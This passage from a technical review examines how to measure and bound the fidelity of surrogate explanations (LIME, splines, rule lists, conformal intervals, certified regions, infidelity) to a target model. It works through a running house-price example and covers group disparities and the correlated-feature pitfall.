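Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, changed the target model instead. During training, their method, ExpO, samples points near each training input, fits a linear formula to f's predictions there, and penalises f for the mean squared gap between the two, so f becomes nearly linear around each input. On the housing data, this cut the mean squared gap of LIME's explanations from 0.140 to 0.057, and on red wine ratings from 0.033 to 0.0025, while f's accuracy stayed about the same. The method only helps people who can retrain the model, and the explanations then describe a different model from the one they started with.

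In their results for LIME, the gap at x and the gap in the neighbourhood were almost identical on all seven regression datasets. This would happen if LIME had fitted its formula over a much wider region than the test neighbourhood, so that near x the formula is simply too high or too low, as with the flat for which it gives 248 and f gives 240.

In *MASALA* (2024), Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues tried to remove the width setting. Their method plots f's predictions against each feature and cuts the feature's range into intervals where the relation is roughly linear. The neighbourhood of x consists of the training inputs that fall in the same interval as x on every feature. The method uses no random variations at explanation time, so repeated explanations of the same input are identical.

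They tested MASALA on two regression models but measured only the absolute gap at x. For a model that predicts the remaining life of jet engines, MASALA's average gap was 35.9, against 60.5 for the best setting of its rivals, LIME and a variant called CHILLI. For a network that predicts the temperature at Heathrow Airport, MASALA's average gap was 0.50 degrees, and LIME's was 0.0 at its narrowest setting. Plumb's objection applies to LIME's result, because a meaningless flat line would also score 0.0. LIME's explanations at that setting also varied a lot from run to run. A large gap at x is more informative, because even a flat line avoids it, and none of the methods did well on the engines.

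The newest of these methods keeps a fixed width and makes the surrogate more flexible. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, use splines, linear formulas that can bend at certain values of a feature. They generate variations directly from the chosen neighbourhood, a technique they take from an earlier method, LEMON, which fits ordinary linear formulas. LIME instead samples widely and gives distant variations less weight. Over five datasets, three classifiers and six widths, the splines' RMSE was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. Two of the fifteen combinations of dataset and classifier look like this:

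| Width | Wine, random forest: LIME | LEMON | Splines | Liver disease, naive Bayes: LIME | LEMON | Splines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 0.118 | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0.449 | 0.295 | 0.147 |
| 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.030 | 0.296 | 0.239 | 0.175 |
| 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| LIME's default (about 2.7 and 2.5) | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
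| 4.0 | 0.545 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

LIME and LEMON both fit linear formulas, so the difference between them comes mostly from the fitting distribution. LEMON and the splines fit on the distribution that the test uses, and LIME doesn't. By the paper's averages, LEMON's RMSE is 47% lower than LIME's.

The splines' advantage over LIME is also less impressive than it looks at large widths. The outputs are probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicts 0.5 has an RMSE of at most 0.5, but LIME's RMSE reaches 0.545 in the table and 0.985 elsewhere. LEMON has a lower RMSE than the splines in two of the ninety comparisons.

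The liver data are an exception to the rule that smaller neighbourhoods give smaller gaps. As the neighbourhood widens, the RMSE rises at first and then falls almost to zero, probably because most inputs in a very wide neighbourhood lie where the classifier's probability is close to 0 or 1. A regression model whose predictions keep changing with distance would have no region this easy to fit, and how much splines would help there is an open question. For the flat, just one bend in the line would remove much of the gap.

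### Inputs without a prediction

Some surrogates, such as ITER's rules, give no prediction for some inputs, and a gap measure can only average over the rest.

Suppose we turn surrogate B into a list of rules and delete the rule for house 6. On the remaining houses, its MAE falls from 10 to 0 and its R² rises to 1, although it now explains less. If we instead require a prediction for every house and use 300, the mean of f's prices, as the default, the gap on house 6 is 100 and the MAE rises to 16.7, which reflects that the deletion made the surrogate worse.

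A paper should at least report coverage next to the gap. To compare two rule lists fairly, one can also compute both gaps on the inputs that both lists cover, or give both lists the same default. The uncovered inputs are probably not random, because an algorithm that keeps only good rules tends to leave out inputs where f is hard to describe.

Giving no explanation can still be right. Plumb and colleagues discuss people who keep a small collection of local explanations and want to reuse them for new inputs. MAPLE can check how likely a new input is under each explanation's neighbourhood. If it is unlikely under all of them, none should be used, because a homeowner is better off with no explanation than with one for a different kind of house.

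### Groups with larger gaps

An average can also hide a group of people for whom the surrogate works badly. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this by computing the agreement rate separately by sex or race on four classification tasks: predicting income, bar exam results, death in intensive care and reoffending.

When LIME explained a neural network, the agreement rates for women and men on the income data differed by 20.6 percentage points. On the bar exam data, the racial group with the lowest agreement rate, out of five, was 21.4 points below the average. When the target was a logistic regression, which is much closer to linear, these figures were 2.4 and 2.0 points. Surrogates that cover all inputs also fell short for some groups, by up to 13.5 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest one.

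Retraining the surrogates with more weight on their mistakes reduced the differences on three of the four datasets. Giving each group equal numbers in the fitting data mostly didn't help, and in one case it made things considerably worse.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports the view that minority groups get less reliable explanations because training data contain too few of their members. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated data and LIME in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. Varying a group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% produced differences in agreement of at most 1.6 points. Differences reached 4.5 points when the training data left out part of the group's range, and 27.6 points when a feature affected the outcome differently in the two groups. If the simulated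 pattern holds for real data, collecting more records from an underrepresented group won't be enough. On the real income data, however, a larger share of the disadvantaged group reduced the differences for logistic regression.

All of these results are for classifiers, but one finding by Balagopalan and colleagues applies directly to numbers. Write m₁ and m₂ for the surrogate's mean signed difference from f in two groups. Since g(x) is f(x) plus the signed difference, averaging within each group and subtracting gives

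(difference between the groups' average g) = (difference between their average f) + (m₁ − m₂)

Suppose women own houses 1 to 3 and men own houses 4 to 6. On average, f prices the men's houses 120 thousand euros higher. Surrogate B's signed differences average 0 for the women's houses and −20 for the men's, so B shows a disparity of only 100. Someone who used B to check whether f treats the two groups differently would underestimate the disparity by a sixth. Surrogate C is off by 10 on every house but shows the full 120, because its error is the same in both groups.

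A regression audit therefore needs at least the MAE and the mean signed difference for each group. The MAE measures how far the surrogate's predictions are from f's on average, and the mean signed difference shows whether the surrogate distorts comparisons between groups. R² is a poor choice here because it also depends on how much f's predictions vary within each group. The unit also matters, because the group with the larger gap in euros may have the smaller gap in percent. In small groups, a single house can decide the result, as house 6 does for the men.

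## From an average gap to a bound on one prediction

Someone who looks up a single house in a surrogate tree wants to know how far the tree's price may be from f's price for that house. An MAE of 12 thousand euros hardly helps, because the gap on this house could be zero or 100 thousand. The MAE does imply that at most a tenth of all houses have gaps above 120 thousand euros, since otherwise those houses alone would push the mean above 12 thousand. But a bound of ten times the average is too loose for most purposes.

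Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed, usually gives a much tighter bound. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows when the aim is to bound the gap:

1. Fit g to f's predictions on one set of inputs.
2. Take n other inputs, called calibration inputs, and compute |f(x) − g(x)| for each.
3. Sort these gaps from smallest to largest.
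4. Choose an error rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% confidence. Take the gap at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and call it q.
5. For a new input x, report g(x) ± q.

Suppose the gaps on 19 calibration houses, in thousands of euros, are the whole numbers from 1 to 15, then 17, 20, 24 and 47. Their mean is 12. For 90% confidence the rank is 20 · 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest gap, 24. If the tree predicts a price of 310 for a new house, the interval for f's price runs from 286 to 334.

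To prove this, we sort the gaps for the new house and the 19 calibration houses from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes the new house from the others, its gap is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. Its gap is no larger than q if it is in one of the first 18, which has a chance of 18/20, or 90%. In general, the chance is at least 1 − α and, if no two gaps are equal, less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

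The bound assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 20 houses is equally likely. This is true if the houses are independent draws from the same distribution. The bound holds for any type of f or g and any distribution of the gaps.

Higher confidence requires more calibration inputs. With 19 houses, 95% confidence gives rank 19 and a bound of 47. At 99%, the rank would be 20, but there are only 19 houses, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound at 99% requires at least 99 houses.

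The bound can also depend heavily on the chosen confidence level. If the six houses from the earlier example serve as calibration inputs, the bound for surrogates A and C is 10 at both 70% and 80% confidence. The bound for B rises from 0 at 70% to 60 at 80%, because five of its gaps are zero and the sixth is 60.

### Who needs the bound, and what it takes to compute

Anyone who can run f on the new house can get the exact gap by subtracting one prediction from the other. The bound is useful when f is unavailable, for instance because a customer has only a printed copy of the tree, or when f is slow. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (Dubey, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) deals with slow functions. Its surrogates are neural networks that take microseconds to approximate particle-physics calculations lasting minutes or hours. These surrogates are not readable, but like g,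 they approximate a function that can be computed.

Dubey and colleagues also mention a one-sided version, which ranks the signed differences. This suits a bank that lends against g's prices and worries only that they might be far above f's.

Calibration requires f's predictions but no sale prices, so an agency with 500 recorded sales and descriptions of 50,000 other houses can calibrate on the descriptions. These houses have to come from the same distribution as the houses people will look up, so random variations of a few houses would not work. Leaving out the houses f was trained on is also safer, because f may have learned quirks of those houses that make the gaps on them different from the gaps on new houses.

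### Intervals in the leaves of a tree

Johansson, Sonstrod and colleagues (2022), in *Rule extraction with guarantees from regression models*, apply conformal prediction to surrogate trees. Ordinary extraction does not guarantee a tree's fidelity on new data, which they consider a severe drawback. They add a prediction interval to each leaf of a standard regression tree. Depending on the setup, either fidelity or accuracy equals the chosen confidence level in the long run. Ranking |f(x) − g(x)| gives an interval for f's prediction, while ranking |y − g(x)| gives one for the true outcome and requires known outcomes. The intervals were valid in tests on 20 public data sets.

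With the basic procedure, every leaf gets an interval of the same width, even if g follows f closely in one leaf and poorly in another. Johansson and colleagues therefore also use normalised intervals. They divide each gap by s(x), an estimate of how difficult the input is, before ranking the gaps, and the interval becomes g(x) ± q · s(x). If s(x) is 5 for small flats and 20 for villas, and q is 1.8, the bounds are 9 and 36 thousand euros. If s(x) estimates difficulty poorly, the interval widths suit individual inputs less well, but the overall guarantee still holds.

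A third option is to calibrate each leaf separately. Linusson and Johansson's tutorial slides, *conformal prediction* (2014), compare all three options on a small tree for mortgage data at 90% confidence. Their intervals are for true outcomes, but the construction would be the same for f's predictions.

| Leaf's prediction | Same width everywhere | Normalised by leaf | Each leaf calibrated separately |
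|---|---|---|---|
| 0.078 | 0 to 0.227 | 0 to 0.216 | 0.011 to 0.144 |
| 0.185 | 0.035 to 0.335 | 0.050 to 0.320 | 0.144 to 0.226 |
| 0.293 | 0.143 to 0.443 | 0.157 to 0.429 | 0.231 to 0.355 |
| 0.394 | 0.244 to 0.544 | 0.257 to 0.531 | 0.332 to 0.456 |
| 0.689 | 0.539 to 0.839 | 0.539 to 0.839 | 0.468 to 0.910 |

The last column shows how uneven the errors were. In the first four leaves, the standard intervals were much wider than necessary. In the fifth they were too narrow, so they must have missed more than 10% of the cases there. Normalising by the standard deviation of the training data in each leaf did little to correct this.

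### The version for classifiers

The leaves of the liver-enzyme tree in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* contain a different kind of interval. A regression leaf gives a distance for a fixed probability, whereas a leaf in this classification tree gives a range for the probability that the tree and the network assign the same label. One rule, which predicts no inhibition for molecules that dissolve poorly in fat, has a fidelity between 96.1% and 100%. For another group of molecules the interval is 45.1% to 65.6%, and Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl label that leaf "indecisive". The network may still be right about those molecules, but the tree can't explain the network's predictions for them.

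They obtain these intervals with the Venn-Abers method, which uses held-out cases to convert the tree's scores into probabilities. It does this twice for each new case, once assuming that the network gives the case the first label and once assuming the second. The two resulting probabilities are the ends of the interval.

On 25 data sets, the fidelity estimates of uncalibrated trees were 6 percentage points too high on average, and 19 points too high on the worst data set. After calibration the estimates were 0.7 points too low on average. Holding back a third of the training data for calibration lowered average fidelity only from 88.3% to 88.2%.

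Each interval describes a group of molecules with similar scores, so the tree may match the network on most of the group but not on the molecule in question. The paper's conclusion is therefore too strong when it says that a user would then know exactly how well the tree approximates the network for every instance.

### Nine houses in ten

The same limitation applies to the regression bound. Both f and g are fixed functions, so for any particular house the interval either contains f's price or doesn't. The 90% is a probability over randomly drawn houses. Someone who looks up many houses from the right distribution can expect the interval to contain f's price for about 90% of them, but won't know which ones.

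The failures may all fall on one group. If 90% of the houses are flats and 10% are villas, an interval that holds for every flat and no villa has exactly the promised 90% coverage. Dubey and colleagues describe this pattern in physics, where intervals that are too wide in easy regions can offset those that are too narrow in hard ones.

Calibrating each group separately solves the problem for groups chosen in advance, if they are large enough. With three villas among the calibration houses, the rank for 90% confidence is ⌈4 · 0.9⌉ = 4, which is more than the number of villas, so there is no finite bound for them. A finite bound at this confidence level requires at least nine villas.

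Dubey and colleagues propose a compromise, FALCON, for regions with little data. It computes a bound in each of several probe regions and interpolates between them, so the bound varies smoothly with the input. Interpolation alone would break the guarantee over all inputs, so FALCON then rescales the gaps by the interpolated bound and repeats the ranking step, which restores the guarantee. Coverage within a region is still only approximate.

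The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a small set can be unlucky. In the example with 19 houses, the interval covers less than a share c of all houses if at least 18 of the 19 calibration gaps belong to the smallest share c of gaps. The probability of this is

19 · c¹⁸ · (1 − c) + c¹⁹

The "90%" interval has a 42% chance of covering fewer than 90% of houses and an 8% chance of covering fewer than 80%. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a guarantee about the coverage of the particular predictor the user has. In the house example, using the largest gap, 47, instead of the 18th would raise the chance of covering at least 90% of houses from 58% to 86%.

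They focus on engineering, where each calibration point can require a long simulation. For a pricing model, a thousand calibration houses may take only a few seconds to compute, and with that many, coverage will usually be within two percentage points of 90%. Small calibration sets remain a problem for rare groups, such as the villas.

### Shifts, selection and wide intervals

If people use the surrogate on a different kind of house from those in the calibration set, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Selection can also break exchangeability. A buyer who looks up only the houses that seem like bargains based on g's predictions will see an unusually large share of houses for which g predicts a lower price than f does.

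In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) construct an extreme case in which two models are identical except that the second gives a large weight to an extra input, which is zero throughout the calibration data. Suppose the input marks flood zones, and no calibration house is in one. A surrogate then gets the same q for both models. If the authorities later redraw the flood map, the second model's predicted prices drop sharply for many houses, and the bound fails for those houses. The problem can also arise when the extra input varies slightly. With a standard deviation of up to 0.1, the two models' conformal coverage still differed by less than 0.005.

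Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting such a difference beforehand requires access to the model's internals, such as its gradients. But their theorem covers only checks on data from the calibration distribution. Someone who can query f could find the effect by inventing a few houses in flood zones, but only if they thought to try it.

A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. A surrogate that prices every house at 300 thousand euros also gets a valid interval, perhaps ± 100 thousand. Linusson and Johansson point out that all conformal predictors are valid, so the main criterion for comparing them is interval size. At a fixed confidence level, q can therefore serve as a gap measure. It is roughly the tolerance at which 90% of houses count as agreements.

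### Guarantees about other quantities

Several methods with similar names don't bound the gap between g and f. *Calibrated Explanations for Regression*, for example, gives intervals for the true outcome and for the weight of each feature. Löfström and colleagues designed it because existing local explanations don't quantify the uncertainty of feature importance. An interval of 280 to 330 thousand euros from this method is a range for the sale price and doesn't measure a surrogate's fidelity.

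In *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression* (2023), Alkhatib, Bostrom and colleagues train fast models to approximate SHAP's feature contributions and attach intervals with guarantees to the approximated values. The intervals bound the distance from SHAP's own values, whether or not those describe f well. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) addresses fidelity more directly. Its explanations are sufficient to reproduce the classifier's prediction at a confidence level the user chooses, but that prediction is a label rather than a number.

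### Regions where the gap stays small

Conformal prediction bounds the gap for a given distribution of inputs. One can instead fix the bound and look for the region of inputs where it holds. For the flat with the surrogate 248 + 2.5t, the gap of 0.02 · |t² − 400| is at most 10 for all t between −30 and 30. The owner can therefore use the formula for flats up to 30 square metres smaller or larger, and it will differ from the model by at most 10 thousand euros. No region containing the flat meets a limit of 5 thousand, because the gap at the flat itself is 8 thousand.

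When f is a black box, nobody can check every input in a region. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that searches for the largest box around x in which the fidelity, 1 − |f − g|, never falls below a threshold. The algorithm samples inputs from a candidate box and queries f. It tries a larger box if every sampled input meets the threshold, and a smaller one if any input fails.

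The sample can miss a small pocket of large gaps. With Q uniformly random queries, the chance of hitting a pocket that fills a share p of the region is at least 1 − exp(−Qp). A thousand queries will almost certainly find a pocket that fills 1% of the region, but they have only about a 10% chance of finding one that fills 0.01%. In a test with ten features, where the correct half-width of the box was known to be 0.1, two search strategies found 0.1 after 10,000 queries, but a third returned 0.117 and so certified a box that was too large.

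On credit data, reusing LIME's explanations within their certified regions covered the data set with about a tenth as many explanations. However, these experiments used a lenient threshold of 0.75, which accepts gaps of up to 0.25 between probabilities.

If f can't change faster than a known rate, we can bound the gap between f and g in a small region without any queries. Suppose f changes by at most 4 thousand euros per square metre, g changes by 2.5 thousand, and the two agree at the flat. In the worst case they move in opposite directions and separate by 6.5 thousand per square metre, so the gap is at most 13 thousand within two square metres. This bound is certain but covers very few flats.

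In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) give each feature its own lower and upper limit. This makes the region easy to read, for example 70 to 110 square metres and at most 4 kilometres from the centre. They require the gap to be below a threshold ε in at least 99% of the region's volume, with 99% confidence. A single test takes 459 random inputs from the region, all of which must pass. If more than 1% of the region failed, the chance of 459 passes in a row would be below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%.

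Finding the largest such box is much harder than testing one. In the worst case, the number of evaluations grows at least as fast as the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for ten features and about 155 million for thirty. Havasi and colleagues therefore settle for a large box, which they build by merging single features step by step. Also, 99% of the box's volume may not contain 99% of the real houses in it, because much of the box may be empty and the bad 1% may contain many houses.

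Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, prove a bound on an average instead. They recode each input as a list of yes-or-no features and explain f(x) with a linear formula that uses at most k of them and must equal f(x) exactly at x. In their example, a loan rate of 8% breaks down into −3 points for low debts and +11 for a short credit history. The question is how much f varies among applicants to whom the formula assigns the same 8%. Koriche and colleagues call the mean squared difference from f(x) within this group the relevance error, and show that

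relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error

The fidelity error is the mean squared gap over a neighbourhood of x, and both errors have the same scaling factor. A larger σ means a tighter neighbourhood. The proof uses the probability that a random neighbour shares all k features with x, which is 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. The group makes up at least that share of the neighbourhood, and the average over part of the neighbourhood is at most the overall average divided by that part's share. With k = 5, this division multiplies the overall average by at most 1.27 for σ = 3, but by up to 32 for σ = 0, where all inputs are equally likely. The bound is therefore informative only for fairly tight neighbourhoods. Individual applicants in the group can still get very different rates.

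In their experiments, LIME's formulas did not reproduce f(x) at x. This sometimes gave LIME a lower fidelity error, but its relevance error was consistently higher. In the flat example, forcing the line through f's price at the flat gives 240 + 2.5t. This cuts the gap there from 8 thousand euros to zero, but it raises the RMSE over the fitting neighbourhood from 11.3 to 13.9 thousand and shrinks the region where the gap is at most 10 thousand from 30 square metres either side of the flat to 22.

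## What a small gap leaves open: accuracy, slopes and reasons

People usually treat a surrogate's coefficients and splits as facts about the target model, as well as using its predictions. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) describes the usual assumption that features appearing high and often in a surrogate tree are also important in the target model. The reasoning is that g predicts what f predicts, so g's structure must show how f works.

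Even when the gap between a surrogate and f is guaranteed to be small, the surrogate can predict sale prices badly, react differently from f when a feature changes, or rely on a feature that f ignores.

### Accuracy

Jackson Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* compares three models on each data set: a neural network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions, and a linear baseline fitted directly to the true outcomes. The linearity score, the R² between surrogate and network, measures how close the network's function is to a straight line or plane, without using the true outcomes. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve y = x · sin(x) with some noise. The network fitted the curve well, with an R² of 0.98, and its linearity score was −0.01.

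The results for a data set of medical insurance costs are more surprising:

| Model | R² against the network | R² against the true costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear baseline | not reported | 0.78 |

The surrogate follows the network closely but predicts costs worse than an ordinary linear regression. Eshbaugh's explanation is that a linear surrogate can't reproduce the non-linear part of the network's predictions, which gives the network its advantage. That explains the fall from 0.87 for the network to 0.78 for the regression, but not the further fall to 0.67 for the surrogate, because the regression is linear too.

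If all three models were fitted and scored on the same inputs by least squares, the surrogate and the baseline would differ only by the linear trend in the network's errors. That trend would account for 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11 of the variance in costs, while the network's total squared error is 0.13 of it. Removing the trend would raise the network's R² to 0.98. Training on these costs is very unlikely to leave a trend that is so easy to remove, so some of the drop probably comes from differences between the fitting and test data, or between the fitting procedures. Repeating the experiment with several random splits would help to show how much.

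For Californian house values, Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle 80% of incomes and also tested it on the bottom and top 10%. The errors below are measured against the true values.

| Incomes | Linearity score | Network's RMSE | Surrogate's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Top 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

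The surrogate is much less accurate than the network for middle incomes but more accurate for top incomes. The linearity score is about the same in both ranges, so it can't be used to predict this reversal. At the top, both models are extrapolating beyond the incomes they were fitted on, and the surrogate's straight line happens to do it better.

Fidelity is meant to measure agreement with a model, not accuracy, and Eshbaugh describes it this way too. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) states that a good explanation method needs high fidelity for good and bad models alike. The insurance surrogate may be a fair summary of the network's broad trends.

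The result is still a reason to avoid two uses of a high score. An insurer might replace the network with the surrogate because 0.92 sounds high, although the baseline is just as readable and more accurate. The triangle inequality limits how much accuracy the insurer can lose, but at an R² of 0.92 the RMSE between the surrogate and the network is still 28% of the standard deviation of the network's predictions. An analyst might also use the surrogate to explain why the network beats linear regression. A linear surrogate can't show this, because the network's advantage over the best linear model comes from nonlinear effects.

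### Slopes

Suppose the surrogate is only meant to explain f, so its accuracy doesn't matter. Its coefficients can still be wrong about how f responds to a change. Take one feature x, spread evenly from 0 to 10, and let

f(x) = x + 0.1 · sin(100x) and g(x) = x

The gap is never more than 0.1. The mean squared gap is about 0.005 and the variance of f's predictions is about 8.3, so R² is about 0.999. But the slope of f is 1 + 10 · cos(100x), which runs from −9 to 11, while the slope of g is always 1. On about 47% of the range, f falls as x increases while g rises.

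A smaller, faster wave can make the gap as small and the range of slopes as wide as one likes. With 0.001 · sin(100,000x) instead, the gap is at most 0.001, but f's slope ranges from −99 to 101.

A small gap does limit how wrong the surrogate can be about larger changes. If g never differs from f by more than ε, the change in g between two inputs differs from the change in f by at most 2ε, since each end contributes at most ε. Suppose the largest gap is 10 thousand euros and g adds 2.5 thousand for one extra square metre. The change in f could be anything from a fall of 17.5 thousand to a rise of 22.5 thousand. If g adds 125 thousand for 50 extra square metres, f must add between 105 and 145 thousand. The surrogate therefore shows roughly how much f adds for 50 square metres, but not whether f adds anything for one. An average gap gives no such guarantee for a particular pair of homes.

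The reverse inference is safer: if g and f agree at one flat and have similar slopes around it, the gap stays small nearby.

### Measuring changes instead of values

Some measures compare changes in output directly. The best known is the infidelity of Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, who contrast it with measures that ask an explanation to match the model's values. The explanation is a list of weights φ, one per feature. A random change I is subtracted from the input x, and the weights are used to predict what this does to the output:

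infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here φ · I multiplies each feature's weight by the change in that feature and adds up the results. If the weights are the coefficients of a linear surrogate, φ · I equals g(x) − g(x − I). With d for the signed difference g − f, the formula becomes

infidelity = average of (d(x) − d(x − I))²

Any constant offset cancels when infidelity is calculated, so a linear surrogate that is always 10 thousand euros too high, like surrogate C, has an infidelity of zero, and so does one that is always a million euros too high. Infidelity therefore can't replace a gap measure if people also use the surrogate's prices.

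Infidelity can also miss wrong slopes. If the gap is never more than ε, infidelity can't exceed 4ε², which is 0.04 in the wave example. The table shows the effect of step size at x = 1.6π (about 5.0265), where f's slope is 11.

| Step I | Change in g | Change in f | Infidelity | Error per unit of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.0071 | 8.4 |
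| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.0030 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.949 | 0.0026 | 0.05 |

A tiny step barely changes either output, so infidelity is lowest for the smallest step, even though g is most misleading there. Dividing the error by the size of the step corrects this.

The distribution of the steps I also largely determines which explanation method has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that when each step changes one feature by an ever smaller amount, the weights with the lowest infidelity approach f's slopes. If the only step is from x to a fixed baseline input, the best weights are any whose contributions add up to the total change in f. Another distribution leads to Shapley values, which SHAP estimates.

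The step should match the question. If an owner is planning an extension of 10 square metres, the step should be 10 square metres. Tiny steps would be useless if f were a random forest, because its slope is zero almost everywhere.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested infidelity and three related measures on regression trees, whose workings are known. The trees predicted a number from images of simple shapes, and each explanation marked the pixels the tree had used. The researchers considered these explanations perfect, so infidelity should have been 0. It averaged 6.0 on images with plain backgrounds, with a maximum of 481, and about 86 million on images with textured backgrounds. The other three measures, for which 1 is perfect, averaged between 0.22 and 0.79 on plain backgrounds. The researchers conclude that none of the four measures is reliable enough for real use.

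For infidelity, that conclusion is too strong. They weighted each pixel by impurity, a quantity that trees use to choose splits. Impurity is never negative and does not measure how much the output changes when the pixel changes. An explanation that includes exactly the right pixels can therefore still score poorly on infidelity. The much worse results on textured backgrounds do support their other concern, that altering pixels produces images unlike any the model has seen.

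### The wrong feature

A surrogate can even have the right slope on the wrong feature. Let x₁ be a house's floor area and x₂ its number of rooms, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.99. Let

f = 2x₁ and g = 2x₂

The mean squared gap is four times the variance of x₁ − x₂, or 4 · (1 + 1 − 2 · 0.99) = 0.08. The variance of f is 4, so R² is 1 − 0.08/4 = 0.98. For any correlation ρ, the same calculation gives R² = 2ρ − 1. In the breast tumour data that Burger used, radius and perimeter have a correlation of about 0.998, so confusing them in this way would still give an R² of about 0.996.

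g predicts f's prices very well on ordinary houses. But knocking two rooms into one lowers g's price without changing f's, and building an extension onto the living room raises only f's price.

Least squares would avoid this mistake if it could use both features, because f is exactly linear and the fit would recover 2x₁. The mistake can happen when floor area is missing from the surrogate's inputs, or when a limit on the number of terms forces a choice between two similar features and f is too complicated for the choice to be obvious. More generally, a surrogate that looks faithful can omit features that the target model depends on. In Burger's experiment with census data, the most important feature often changed while the gap hardly did, so the gap may be a poor guide to which features matter. Burger does not consider either set of coefficients automatically wrong, since linear formulas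 can describe different aspects of a non-linear model. This reasoning does not apply to the house example, because f does not use the number of rooms.

Checking whether the coefficients are stable doesn't solve the problem. *φ-Table* (2025) recommends reporting a surrogate's R² together with the stability of its coefficients, measured by refitting the surrogate on random resamples of the same data. Coefficients that vary widely between resamples are a useful warning. But a surrogate that can only use the number of rooms will be wrong about f even though every large resample gives it a coefficient close to 1.98 and an R² of 0.98.

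### Changing one feature alone

The direct test is to change one feature, hold the others fixed, and see whether both models respond the same way. Raising x₁ by 1 raises f by 2 and leaves g unchanged, while raising x₂ by 1 raises g by 2 and leaves f unchanged. Another test is to shuffle each column of the data independently, which breaks the correlation, and measure the gap again. The mean squared gap rises from 0.08 to 8, and R² falls from 0.98 to −1.

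These tests need inputs that hardly ever occur. With a correlation of 0.99, the difference x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so raising x₁ alone by 1 moves the house seven standard deviations away from the usual relation between area and rooms. A neural network's predictions could be arbitrary there, and we would learn little from them about how it prices real houses. A step of 0.1 is safer because it keeps most houses within the normal range, and it still raises f by 0.2 while leaving g unchanged. Realistic inputs are the right choice for measuring the gap, but the more correlated their features are, the weaker the gap is as evidence of which feature f uses.

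Tests that remove whole features raise another difficulty. Suppose f adds 10,000 euros for a house with a garden, a terrace or both, and 4,000 euros for a garage. If a house has all three, f adds 14,000 euros. Is the garden or the garage the better single-feature explanation?

| | Garden | Garage |
|---|---|---|
| Amount left if the house has only this feature | 10 thousand | 4 thousand |
| Amount lost if the house lacks only this feature | 0 | 4 thousand |

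The garden supports the price better on its own, but removing it makes no difference because the terrace is still there. Researchers call the first criterion sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this disagreement is not a measurement error. "Because of the garden" can mean that the garden is enough for the price or that the price depends on it, and each criterion tests a different claim.

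Shanklin and colleagues point out that regression also requires first deciding which changes in the prediction count in the explanation's favour. With a classifier, a feature supports the predicted label if removing it lowers that label's score, but a price has no such direction. A busy road that lowers a price by 20 thousand euros explains the price as much as a garden that raises it by the same amount.

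### Comparing feature attributions

Another approach is to explain both models with the same method and compare the explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues call this internal faithfulness. A typical version computes SHAP values for f and g on the same inputs and counts how many of the most important features the two models share. Another compares counterfactuals, the changes to an input that would alter each model's output.

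*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) uses a ranking score that is close to 1 when the surrogate preserves the target's order of feature importance. According to the paper, surrogates of different types can be equally accurate while relying on different features. The score uses only the size of the SHAP values, so it would not detect the error if extra floor area raised the price in f but lowered it by the same amount in the surrogate.

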